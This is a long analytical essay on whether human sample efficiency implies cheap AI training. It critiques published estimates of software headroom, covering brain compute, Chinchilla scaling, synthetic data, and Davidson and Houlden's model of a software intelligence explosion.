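In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this result, which he rounds to a factor of about 10, to answer people who think that a brain-sized model would learn as efficiently as a brain. The parameter and data terms are added together, so removing one leaves the other unchanged, and no number of parameters makes up for too little data. He writes that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, and concludes that they must be on a different scaling curve. Different constants would hardly change this. If a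 and b were equal, b would have to be about 0.06 for unlimited parameters to reduce the data needed by a factor of 100,000, and the measured values are around 0.3.

The factor of 7 to 10 applies only to compute-optimal models, but most current models have far fewer parameters for the amount of text they train on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, while Besiroglu and colleagues put the optimum at around 20. If the formula holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and if we treat the model as an ordinary network with 49 billion parameters, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 30 with the original constants and nearly 80 with the corrected ones. This extrapolates the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, but it suggests that size could account for more of the gap than Patel allows.

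If data means words, even a factor of 80 leaves a gap of more than 1,000-fold. If data includes everything the senses take in, the lowest estimate of the gap was about 40-fold, which size alone might account for. So Patel's conclusion is convincing for words but much less so for experience as a whole. A commenter on *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* raises a more basic objection, calling it "bizarre" to apply a formula for current language models to people. That objection matters if the formula is used to predict how a brain should learn, but Patel only needs it to describe what happens when today's networks get bigger.

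Network size may matter more for driving. A LessWrong post, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), points out that the network that steers a Tesla has to fit into the car's computer. The widely installed version has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is over 1,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. Tesla has to make up for the small network with more driving data. In the comments, the post's writer gives a 60% chance that a vastly larger relative of the Atari agent EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the constants of a scaling law for human-level driving, but somebody could test it.

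### From human learning to cheap training

A different scaling curve for data tells us nothing yet about computation. Many people nevertheless go straight from the fact that children learn from little data to the expectation that future AI will be cheap to train. The argument needs three premises:

- People reach a given level of performance with far less data than AI.
- They can do this because the brain has a better learning algorithm.
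- That algorithm needs no more computation per sample than AI training does now.

If all of these were true, and the data gap were 120,000-fold, an AI system with the brain's algorithm could match DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 8e19 FLOP of training. A single RTX 4090, the gaming card from the previous section, could do that in 11 days.

Whether people need far less data than AI depends on what counts as data. Byrnes thinks arguing over the ratio misses something more important. In a comment on the LessWrong post, he imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learns to drive in 30 hours with minimal instruction. He argues that no such algorithm exists, because using it would be much easier for a company than what Waymo and Tesla actually do. If he's right, some abilities have no data ratio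 yet, because current methods would not reach human performance with any realistic amount of data.

Several things besides the learning algorithm could explain why people learn video games quickly. Evolved and acquired knowledge explains much of their speed, and a larger network explains some of the rest. What people find rewarding could matter too, and a genome needs little information to encode a preference for novelty. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* reports that Agent57, a program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari test. Those games included Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary agents rarely find any reward.

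Children also choose what to learn about, and in theory a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern Branwen doubts that this explains much, because children will watch the same video hundreds of times. He also doubts that neurons have a better rule for adjusting their connections than backpropagation, the method that trains today's networks. Researchers have proposed biologically realistic rules since 1949, and by his account none has done better.

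That is evidence about the rules people have thought of, and the brain may use a different one. Byrnes accepts that a brain could in principle be something like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, but he thinks the neuroscience is evidence against this. The circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a Transformer, and the brain keeps learning throughout life. A better algorithm probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

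The premise about computation per sample is the weakest, at least on the usual figures. The brain is the only known example of the algorithm in question, and it does 13,000 times as much computation per word as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Some of that computation has nothing to do with learning language, and a future program might not need the rest. But anyone who makes the argument has to show this separately, because it doesn't follow from how few words a child hears.

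### Imagined play, invented text and moving grids

Experiments with neural networks show how learning from less data can affect computation. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without access to the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by paid players, including every mouse movement and key press. A network with 2 billion parameters first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. Then it learned to imitate the players. Finally, the agent practised by trial and error inside the network's predictions, earning a reward when it completed a task.

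Hafner and colleagues tested the trained agent in 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but no earlier agent had found one after learning only from recordings. The best version of OpenAI's VPT trained only on recordings rarely got past making sticks, although OpenAI had collected 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Hafner and colleagues used. The 70,000 hours given earlier for VPT are what OpenAI kept after filtering, which is still about 28 times as much.

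Some of this saving came from better data. A plain imitation network trained on the relevant parts of the same recordings already beat VPT. It learned from the players' real key presses, while VPT learned from another network's guesses at what people on YouTube had pressed. Imagined practice then helped most with the hardest steps, such as getting the iron pickaxe.

Imagined practice also takes computation. For each imagined frame, Dreamer 4 runs a predictor with 1.6 billion parameters four times, on 256 tokens each time. That takes about 3e12 FLOP per frame, and a second of play has 20 frames. The team used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU-v5p chips, each capable of about 4.6e14 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, 256 chips would take 12 days to do the 5e22 FLOP that went into VPT. Without the length of the training run, we can't tell whether Dreamer 4 used as much computation as VPT, but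 it could easily have done so while learning from a small fraction of the data.

The text experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates the computation involved. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a budget of 200 billion tokens, but with only 10 billion tokens of original text. They paired each document with similar ones from the same collection, trained a network to write one document in a pair when given the other, and used it to produce 75 billion tokens of new text. They then trained the model on the new text once and the original 12.5 times, rather than simply repeating the original 20 times.

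| Training text for 200 billion tokens of reading | Average score on six question sets |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, read 20 times | 47.7% |
| The same 10 billion tokens plus 75 billion invented ones | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different tokens | 53.2% |

Training on the invented text gave 42% of the gain that 20 times as much real text would have given, and 48% in a run five times as long. The invented documents helped even though they contained many more factual errors than the real ones, about 15% against 2% in the smaller experiment.

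Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the final run, which takes about 3.6e21 FLOP in each case. The comparison leaves out the computation used to generate the text. Generating 75 billion tokens takes about 4.5e20 FLOP, an eighth of a training run. The network that generated them had also been trained on the original collection. If that first training was as long as the final one, the whole procedure took more than twice as much computation as training on the original collection 20 times. A developer who could get more real text would do better to use it.

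One method saves both data and computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began with grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule sets each cell's next state based on its neighbours. The rule is a tiny neural network with random parameters. Each sequence of grids has a new rule, so a language model can predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the previous grids.

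The largest speed-up mentioned earlier, a factor of 1.6, came from a model with 3 billion parameters that trained on the grids and then on up to 98 billion tokens of web text. That factor already counts the grid tokens, and the model is the same size with or without them, so the training computation also falls by a factor of 1.6. The tiny networks that produce the grids take almost no computation to run. Grids were even better preparation than ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. The gain on practical tests was more modest, with accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rising from 36.6% to 37.9% when 32 attempts were allowed.

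Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The grids seem to give a network a general bias towards finding hidden rules. Such a prior is compact and takes little computation to learn, and evolution could also have supplied it. But a factor of 1.6 is small next to a 100,000-fold data gap. Closing that gap would take about 24 separate improvements of the same size, even if their gains multiplied in full.

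### Whether savings in data have to be paid for

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* draws on all three experiments. It says that training on grids saves both data and computation, but that developers will probably use up such easy gains. Most of the remaining methods that could bring AI closer to human sample efficiency would need more computation than the largest models use now, because they rely on larger networks, imagined experience, or repeated work on old experience. The post therefore argues that human sample efficiency is not evidence of an undiscovered algorithm that saves orders of magnitude of both data and computation.

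Once developers have found every improvement that saves both data and computation, using less of one must, almost by definition, require more of the other. People disagree about how far today's methods are from that point, and three experiments with fairly small networks aren't enough to settle the question.

The brain learns from little data with moderate computation. On the usual estimate, it uses 1e24 FLOP to learn from 200 million words and everything else a child experiences. That is a tenth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used and roughly a thousandth of the speculative figure for the largest model of 2026. The brain's total includes any computation it uses for dreaming, remembering and imagining. So it is possible to learn from little data without using more computation than the largest AI systems do, provided the learner starts with what evolution built into the brain.

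The strength of this reply depends on the brain's true rate of computation. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain learns with so little computation that the post's view, that learning from little data takes a lot of computation, looks far too pessimistic. At the top, the brain uses more computation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, which fits that view. Neither result supports a saving in computation as large as the difference in the number of words they learn from.

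People also disagree about whether imagined experience should count as data. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes grants that it might have needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, but he still thinks the 40 million matter for understanding how the program learns. A person replaying a chess game mentally takes in little else at the time, so replay mostly replaces new experience, whereas a network can do millions of hours of imagined practice on top of its data. Someone who is short of data can reasonably ignore this difference. But for comparing learning algorithms, Byrnes has the stronger argument, because a program that needs 40 million imagined games still learns slowly from each one.

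Branwen finds it increasingly plausible that people learn with less total computation than AI as well as less data, and he proposes how a network might do the same. He suggests training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered collections of text, changing the parameters by unusually large amounts at each step. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly for most of its training, then settle on solutions that generalise well. On the Chinchilla curve, this plan would use more computation, since a network with 100 times the parameters needs about a fifth of the data but 19 times the computation. To save computation, it would have to learn from less than a hundredth of the data. Branwen labels the proposal "unlikely", but he describes a feasible test, which is to train models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps.

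### Training on one gaming card

Byrnes predicts the largest reduction in computation. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that researchers will eventually find a learning algorithm quite unlike that of language models, and that one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He estimates that this training will take a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022.

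Byrnes writes that his guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and in his comment on the LessWrong post he repeats that sample efficiency, or how little data people need, is "not the main reason" for it. Evidence that learning from less data takes more computation therefore doesn't undermine most of his case, and testing his claim requires examining the brain's own computation.

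The table shows how long one RTX 4090 would take to do as much computation as a brain does in a billion seconds, assuming it always runs at its full 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

| The brain's rate | Computation for lifetime learning | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 FLOP/s, the usual estimate | 1e24 FLOP | 380 years |
| 1e14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper limit | 1e23 FLOP | 38 years |
| 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range | 1e22 FLOP | 4 years |
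| 1e12 FLOP/s, Byrnes's limit divided by 100 | 1e21 FLOP | 5 months |

On the usual estimate, the claim is wrong by a factor of hundreds. Even on Byrnes's upper limit for the brain, training would take as long as a person takes to reach middle age. The brain learns by running, so a card that can only just keep up with a brain needs about as long as the brain to learn the same things. To train on one card within a year, a program would have to run on that card about 30 times faster than a person thinks.

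The last row relies on Byrnes's unsupported guess that copying only the brain's method would cut the computation a hundredfold. The guess fits his comparison with 2022, however. Chinchilla, one of that year's large models, took about 5.9e23 FLOP to train, and a card could do a thousandth of that in 82 days. His claims are therefore consistent, but they depend on the brain needing very little computation and on software improving on the brain by a further factor of 100 or so.

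*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* estimates that training would take at least 1,000 times what the best consumer graphics card can provide. Its conclusion about running the finished system is much less certain, since that system could be small. Based on the usual estimate of the brain's computation, one card would need to be about 400 times faster to finish training in a year, which roughly agrees with the paper's training estimate.

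The difference matters more for individuals and small groups than for large companies. At the earlier chip price of $2 an hour, 1e24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and 100,000 such chips could do it in seven hours if the learning could run in parallel. At the same price, 1e21 FLOP costs about $1,400. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system once the algorithm was known.

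## How mixing the three distorts estimates of software headroom

Byrnes's prediction stops at a human-level system trained on one gaming card. An estimate of software headroom has to go further, because it covers how good software could eventually become. Davidson and Houlden give the most detailed estimate. They estimate the distances from ASARA to the human brain and from the brain to the effective limits, then add the two.

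ASARA would by definition give an AI company 900 times as much research labour, with 30 copies for each researcher, all thinking at 30 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training it would take 1e28 FLOP, or about three months on the largest known AI data centre. This is 4 orders of magnitude more than the brain's 1e24 FLOP, but because both figures are uncertain, they give a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap.

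They then estimate that software could improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, for a total of 6 to 16. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent growth rate of effective compute, which would be 12 to 32 years of progress from software alone.

Davidson and colleagues earlier estimated 9 to 15 OOMs by adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs to their estimated 5-OOM gap between AI and the brain. The two totals are therefore not independent evidence about how far software could go beyond the brain.

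### What each gain improves

The 4 to 10 OOMs come from seven sources. Davidson and Houlden express all of them as gains in training efficiency, though they are different kinds of gain. The first two columns below give their list and ranges, and the last is our own classification.

| Source of gain beyond the brain | Factor | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| The brain has too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 | Training compute and runtime, at the cost of needing more data |
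| Little of what a person learns is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | Total data and training compute |
| Learning material could be better | 3 to 300 | Data and training compute |
| Brains have to obey biological constraints | 3 to 100 | Possibly all three |
| People differ in ability | 3 to 10 | Ability at the same training and runtime compute |
| The learning algorithm could be better | 3 to 30 | Data and training compute |
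| AI systems could coordinate better | 3 to 10 | None of the three |

Undertraining has the largest range. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, if one data point is one second of experience. That is one data point for every 100,000 synapses, while a compute-optimal language model gets about 20 tokens for each parameter. Fixing this would require a far smaller network that learns from more data, which would take less computation to train and run but would be less sample-efficient than the brain.

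Relevance and quality concern what the learner studies. A machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused study, so Davidson and Houlden give a system that studies around the clock a factor of at least 3 for relevance. This assumes that sleep and everyday life contribute nothing to a researcher's ability. For quality, they point out that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher, and that AI could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

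The biological constraints affect different measures. Slow signals limit the brain's speed but don't necessarily increase the number of operations it performs. The brain also can't use the same parameters in several places at once, as a convolutional network does, so it probably needs more data. Each synapse changes according to what happens near it, whereas backpropagation adjusts every parameter in a network according to the final error. Today's networks already reuse parameters and learn by backpropagation, so a further gain would have to come from combining these advantages with whatever the brain does better. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that AI hardware has constraints of its own, such as access to memory.

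They derive their figure for differences between people from a gain in ability. They suggest that combining the best human mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by over 100 IQ points. They roughly calculate that doubling lifetime learning compute adds about 30 points, so a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to 10 times as much learning compute. The smarter brain would not need more computation per second, so the gain also applies to runtime efficiency.

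For the learning algorithm, they argue that evolution searches blindly and that the genome has room for only a fairly simple program. AI could write a much more complicated one, or build in knowledge so that the system doesn't have to learn it. Built-in knowledge reduces the data and computation needed for the final training run, but only because somebody has already done the work of acquiring it.

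Copies of an AI system that exchange their internal states directly, instead of using language, might accomplish more as a team. This coordination could matter a great deal to a company, but it does not let any individual copy learn or think with less data or compute. It can be included in a sum of training efficiencies only if one converts the team's extra output into an equivalent amount of training compute.

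One commenter on the paper objected to combining so much under the label "software", and wanted at least to separate efficiency from quality and training from running. The table supports this objection, because a gain of 10 OOMs could mean many AI workers that each need little compute, a few brilliant ones, or a system that learns a new job from a handful of examples, depending on where the gain comes from.

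### Putting a data ratio in a sum of computation

The distance from ASARA to the brain is a ratio of training compute, but a forecaster could easily replace it with the better-known ratio of training words. Suppose developers use ASARA's 1e28 FLOP compute-optimally, with 20 tokens per parameter. ASARA would then have about 9 trillion parameters and train on about 180 trillion tokens, or 140 trillion words. A person encounters about 200 million words, so the data ratio is about 700,000, or 5.8 OOMs.

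The compute ratio is still 4 OOMs, which is smaller than the data ratio because the brain does about 70 times as much computation per word as ASARA does during training. Using the data ratio by mistake would add 1.8 OOMs to the estimated headroom, or nearly two years of AI progress on Davidson and Houlden's conversion.

The data ratio also depends on the model size developers choose. If they trained ASARA on as many tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same 1e28 FLOP would train a smaller model on about 1,000 trillion tokens. The data ratio would rise to about 4 million while the compute ratio stayed at 10,000. An estimate based on the data ratio would show six times as much room for better software, although the developers had only chosen a model that takes less compute to run.

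Sample efficiency matters in its own right when data are scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* answers the objection that automating every job would require millions of recorded examples of each job. It argues that AI could first become superintelligent at AI research inside a data centre. That AI could then invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and companies could collect that many in a few months.

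A more sample-efficient algorithm would shorten the wait for data even if it used as much computation as today's methods, but it would then add nothing to the headroom in training compute.

The opposite mistake is to count a gain from better data without asking where the data will come from. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper pointed out that much recent progress came from using text that already existed, and that more AI researchers can't find another internet's worth of it. Davidson agreed that the lack of careful thought about data is one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He expects that AI systems will have to produce their own data, for example by building simulated environments and doing the tasks themselves. But he thinks internet text is poorly suited to teaching practical work, so material made for the purpose might teach much more per token. The computation needed to make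 that material therefore partly determines how much of the factor of 3 to 300 could come from software.

### How useful each of ASARA's FLOPs is

Comparing 1e28 FLOP with 1e24 FLOP measures efficiency only if both amounts of learning produce equally good thinkers. To meet this condition, Davidson and Houlden assume in a footnote that a runtime FLOP is, on average, equally useful for AI research whether ASARA or a human expert's brain performs it.

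They chose this assumption to fit their definition of ASARA, so it isn't a finding about how efficiently AI will run. Suppose a company runs ASARA on the same chips it used for training, at 1e21 FLOP/s. If a brain does 1e15 FLOP/s and each FLOP on the chips is as useful as one in the brain, those chips can do the work of a million people. If the company has 1,000 researchers, that is 1,000 human equivalents per researcher, close to the 900 in the definition.

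The table shows how the number of workers changes if the assumption is wrong by a factor of ten. Correcting the training gap as well requires a rule for converting a difference in usefulness into training compute. The third column counts a tenfold difference in usefulness as a full order of magnitude of training compute.

| Usefulness of an ASARA FLOP compared with a brain's | Human equivalents per researcher | Gap to the brain, counted one for one | Gap at Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate |
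|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 5 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| Equal | 1,000 | 4 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| Ten times | 10,000 | 3 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs |

The last column uses an estimate from another part of the paper. Davidson and Houlden think that doubling training efficiency helps research as much as quadrupling the number of copies, because it produces smarter systems as well as cheaper ones. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest slightly less than a fourfold increase, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest slightly more. By that estimate, a tenfold difference in usefulness per FLOP is equivalent to only about a threefold difference in training efficiency.

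A tenfold error would therefore change the headroom modestly but the workforce greatly. In the top row, the company has only a ninth of the labour that Davidson and Houlden's definition of ASARA requires, so it hasn't yet built ASARA and would need more chips or a better model to do so. In the bottom row, it would have reached ASARA with a tenth of the chips.

Current systems give no strong reason to expect equality. By the price estimates given earlier, a cheap model needed about a 200th of a person's computation to answer a science question, while GPT-5 may have used up to 50 times a person's computation on two-hour tasks. AI research consists mostly of long tasks, so the second comparison seems more relevant. But ASARA would have to be far more reliable than GPT-5 on long tasks to replace a researcher, and greater reliability would reduce the computation it wastes on failed attempts.

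The brain's uncertain rate of computation creates the same problem. Under ASARA's definition and the assumed 1e21 FLOP/s, each human equivalent uses about 1e15 FLOP/s, whatever a real brain needs. If a brain needs only 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, ASARA uses 100 times as much computation as a brain for the same work. If a brain needs 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the range, ASARA uses a hundredth as much.

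Carlsmith's range also implies that lifetime learning takes between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. Compared with 1e28 FLOP for training ASARA, that puts ASARA 2 to 6 OOMs behind the brain, which is exactly the published range. That range therefore doesn't account for uncertainty about ASARA's training compute, although Davidson and Houlden give that as another reason for widening it. If training ASARA could take anywhere from 1e27 to 1e29 FLOP, the range would be 1 to 7 OOMs.

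### Counting the brain's advantage twice

Multiplying the upper ends of the seven ranges gives 14 OOMs, of which undertraining accounts for up to 5. Davidson and Houlden base this figure on the Chinchilla scaling law. In an appendix, they report that Besiroglu calculated the saving with a program and found 4.5 OOMs. They caution that a brain may follow a quite different law, but argue that undertraining is still plausible because animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years.

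The calculation treats each synapse as a parameter and each second of life as a token. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it goes as follows:

- A network with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 tokens has an error of 0.0065 from its limited size and 1.064 from its limited data, in addition to the error that no model can avoid.
- The compute-optimal model with the same total error has 0.29 billion parameters and trains on 7 billion tokens.
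- By the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, the brain-sized network takes 6e23 FLOP to train and the smaller one takes 1.2e19.

The saving is a factor of 49,000, or 4.7 OOMs. But this also implies that a language model with 0.29 billion parameters would match a human brain. Training it would take about 1/150 of the computation used for GPT-2, or less than two days on an RTX 4090 gaming card. It would have only about three times as many parameters as *Headroom for AI development* suggests for a jumping spider.

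The formula may well correctly predict that an enormous language model trained on only a billion tokens would perform as poorly as a small one. People perform far better than that, so the brain must get much more out of a second of experience than a language model gets out of a token. A second may contain more information, and the brain may have a better learning algorithm, a better starting point, or both.

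If a second of experience is worth many tokens, however, the brain has much more data for its size and is much less undertrained. We calculated the figures in the next table ourselves, using 1e14 synapses, 1e9 data points and four sets of published constants. The first row uses the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues as printed. The second uses them before rounding, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding noticeably biased the formula's predictions. The third uses the correction by Besiroglu and colleagues, and the last uses a newer fit to the Chinchilla data, from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

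| Constants | Model that matches the brain at 1 token per data point | Saving at 1 token | Saving at 1,000 tokens | Saving at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 0.25 billion parameters | 47,000 times | 200 times | 8 times |
| Original, unrounded | 0.35 billion parameters | 35,000 times | 130 times | 6 times |
| Corrected in 2024 | 0.29 billion parameters | 49,000 times | 50 times | 2 times |
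| New fit from 2026 | 0.22 billion parameters | 73,000 times | 17 times | none |

At 100,000 tokens per data point, the saving shrinks from more than 4 OOMs to less than 1. All four rows rely on the same training runs, so they show how sensitive the result is to the fitting method but do not confirm each other. Each row also applies the formula to a network thousands of times larger than any in those runs.

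Davidson and Houlden suppose that a system roughly equal to a person takes 1e28 FLOP to train, which implies a value near 100,000 tokens per second of human experience. For the Chinchilla formula to require that much computation to match the brain, each second has to be worth between about 24,000 and 120,000 tokens, depending on the constants. The brain is then inefficient by a factor of between 1.4 and 7. If ASARA's software is better than that of a 2022 language model, each second has to be worth even more tokens, and that factor is smaller still.

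The sum therefore relies on two incompatible assumptions about how much the brain learns per second. ASARA is 4 OOMs behind the brain only if the brain learns a great deal from each second, but undertraining adds another 4 or 5 OOMs only if the brain learns no more from a second than a language model does from a token. Under the second assumption, today's models would already be far ahead of the brain in training efficiency, so there would be no gap to close.

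The correction changes the final range only slightly. The upper ends of the seven ranges multiply to 9e13, or about 14 OOMs, which Davidson and Houlden thought was extremely high. They suspected some double counting and lowered the top to 10 OOMs. Replacing the 100,000 for undertraining with 8 gives about 7e9, or just under 10 OOMs, so their cut is about the right size to correct for this overlap.

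They made no such cut to the low end of the range, where the lower estimates multiply to 7,290, or about 4 OOMs. If undertraining contributes nothing there, the product is 729, or about 3 OOMs. The range beyond the brain would then be 3 to 10 OOMs, and the total would be 5 to 16 OOMs.

Other entries may overlap too. Biological constraints prevent the brain from using a learning rule like backpropagation, and a better learning rule also counts as an improvement to the learning algorithm. Selecting relevant material also overlaps with improving its quality, since a good course leaves out what the student doesn't need. Nobody has calculated how large these overlaps are. Undertraining is the easiest to check because its estimate comes from a formula.

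### More ability or less computation

A gain of 10 OOMs can mean that a company reaches the same ability with a ten-billionth of the computation, which Davidson and Houlden call the downward direction. It can also mean that the same computation produces an ability that would have taken ten billion times as much with the old software, which they call the upward direction. Their limit of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain is for upward gains. They think the downward limit could be much lower, since nobody could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses for one forward pass.

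The direction matters because, read downward, 6 to 16 OOMs of headroom would mean that software could eventually produce ASARA with between 1e22 and 1e12 FLOP. The lower figure is about what DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses to write ten tokens. Even the middle of the range, 11 OOMs, gives 1e17 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train AlexNet, an image classifier.

The same range, read upward, means that the best possible software could do as much with 1e28 FLOP as ASARA's software could do with 1e34 to 1e44 FLOP. Nothing rules this out as obviously, but it is hard to picture or test, because nobody knows what a system trained with 1e44 FLOP could do, or whether ability would keep rising with more compute up to that point.

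The two directions give the same number only if better software improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. The gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers grows with scale, so a saving measured at an old level of ability understates the gain at a higher one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho estimates that the modern Transformer's advantage is 6.3x at 1e15 FLOP, 26x at 3e16 and, by a long extrapolation, over 20,000x at 1e23. A forecaster could report the same change as less than one order of magnitude or more than four, depending on the scale.

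Most historical measurements are downward, because researchers pick an old achievement and measure how little computation it now takes. Davidson and Houlden cite one such measurement as a reason to doubt their own estimate. Epoch reports that training efficiency for GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it did not find much larger gains over any period. A reader pointed out that there should be less room for improvement in the downward direction, and Davidson agreed that this weakens the case against a high upward limit.

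Davidson described a more relevant measurement. Researchers could train the best model they can with the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, then use old scaling trends to estimate how much computation GPT-2's methods would have needed to match it. He knew of no such data. Until somebody collects it, past efficiency gains provide little evidence for or against an upward limit of 10 OOMs.

### Why the ranges stop where they do

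Several readers thought the ranges had too little support. One asked why better learning material should give a gain of at most 300 times, rather than 3,000 or 3 million, and why a better learning algorithm should give 3 to 30 times. As far as this reader could tell, known physical limits barely restrict either number. The reader worried that a formal model would make such guesses look like evidence.

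Davidson replied that the model is only a few lines of code, and that most of the paper is about estimating the model's inputs. To estimate the distance to the effective limits, he had asked people how software might improve on the brain and how large each gain could be, then had others review the answers. He granted that the figure for a better learning algorithm was especially poorly grounded, because it covered every improvement that nobody had listed separately.

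He also agreed that the uncertainty about the limits is much wider than his range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he maintained that the ranges contain some information. The interviews turned up several important ways to improve on the brain, when they could have turned up none. For some entries, such as undertraining and the share of relevant study, readers can also see roughly where the numbers come from.

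That defence is reasonable for the list as a whole, since it would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible way to learn, but it offers less support for the size of the total. Of the seven factors, undertraining has the most explicit calculation and the widest range, yet it shrinks to almost nothing once we credit the brain with the learning efficiency that the rest of the estimate assumes. The rest of the total comes mostly from informed guesses, and guesses about a factor nobody has measured tend to stay within a few powers of ten.

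Another reader questioned the cap of 10 OOMs, and had noticed that the upper ends multiply to 14 OOMs rather than the 12 the paper originally stated. Davidson corrected the product but left the cap at 10. The reader didn't think 14 was extreme as a limit on what arbitrarily advanced technology could do, and mentioned that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005.

Davidson answered that transistors had more room to improve because they started out far worse than what evolution had produced. For a comparison that starts from the brain, he estimated that Landauer's limit, the least energy physics allows for erasing a bit of information, would permit about 3e19 FLOP per joule, roughly 6 orders of magnitude more than the brain's 5e13.

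But energy per operation depends on hardware and doesn't affect how much a program can achieve with each operation. Davidson and colleagues count about 6 OOMs of possible improvement in chips separately from the 12 in software. The energy comparison is therefore no reason to cap software improvement at 10 OOMs, or at any other number.

How the ranges are combined also affects the width of the result. The lowest total comes from multiplying all the lower ends together, which requires every gain to be small, and the highest requires every gain to be large. If the seven gains were independent, both outcomes would be unlikely, and the plausible range would be narrower than the one between these totals. Readers objected that any single factor could lie far above its listed maximum, which would make the range wider. Davidson and Houlden now state in the paper that some factors, including biological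 constraints and the learning algorithm, could plausibly exceed their upper estimates. Davidson thinks a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

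## What each efficiency does to the size and speed of a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden's simulation of AI progress after a company deploys ASARA has four inputs: the distance to the effective limits, how much ASARA speeds up research at first, the returns to software R&D (r), and how much researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The simulation tracks software as a single quantity. Gains in runtime and training efficiency both raise it, by different amounts, but sample efficiency has no term of its own.

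### How the loop works

S is the level of software, and L is the research labour of the company's AI systems, which grows in proportion to S. C is the compute available for experiments, which stays fixed. Two formulas connect them:

research input = L^α × C^(1 − α)

speed at which S grows = constant × (research input)^λ × S^(1 − β)

α is the share of progress that comes from labour rather than experiments, and its central value is 0.5. The central value of λ is 0.6, so doubling the research effort at any one time produces well under twice the results. β measures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better, and its value is 0.25.

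Dividing the second formula by S gives the growth rate, which is proportional to S^(λα − β). Extra labour pushes the growth rate up, and the growing shortage of easy improvements pulls it down. If p = λα and r = p/β, each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. The effect is small at Davidson and Houlden's central values of p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, where each doubling takes 3.4% less time. At r = 2.5, each takes about 12% less, so doublings come twice as fast after five or six of them.

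Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. They assume that ASARA makes software progress 8 times faster at first, with a range from 2 to 32, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Surveys of researchers gave estimates of 10, 21 and 28 times, depending on the question, and the formulas above give 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

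Davidson and Houlden account for the effective limits by subtracting the same amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on. They acknowledge that this rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limits because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or returns might hold steady until the last order of magnitude.

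### What sets the size and what sets the pace

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years' worth did. The figures for four months were 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden round the main results to 60% and 20% and warn against trusting anything more precise.

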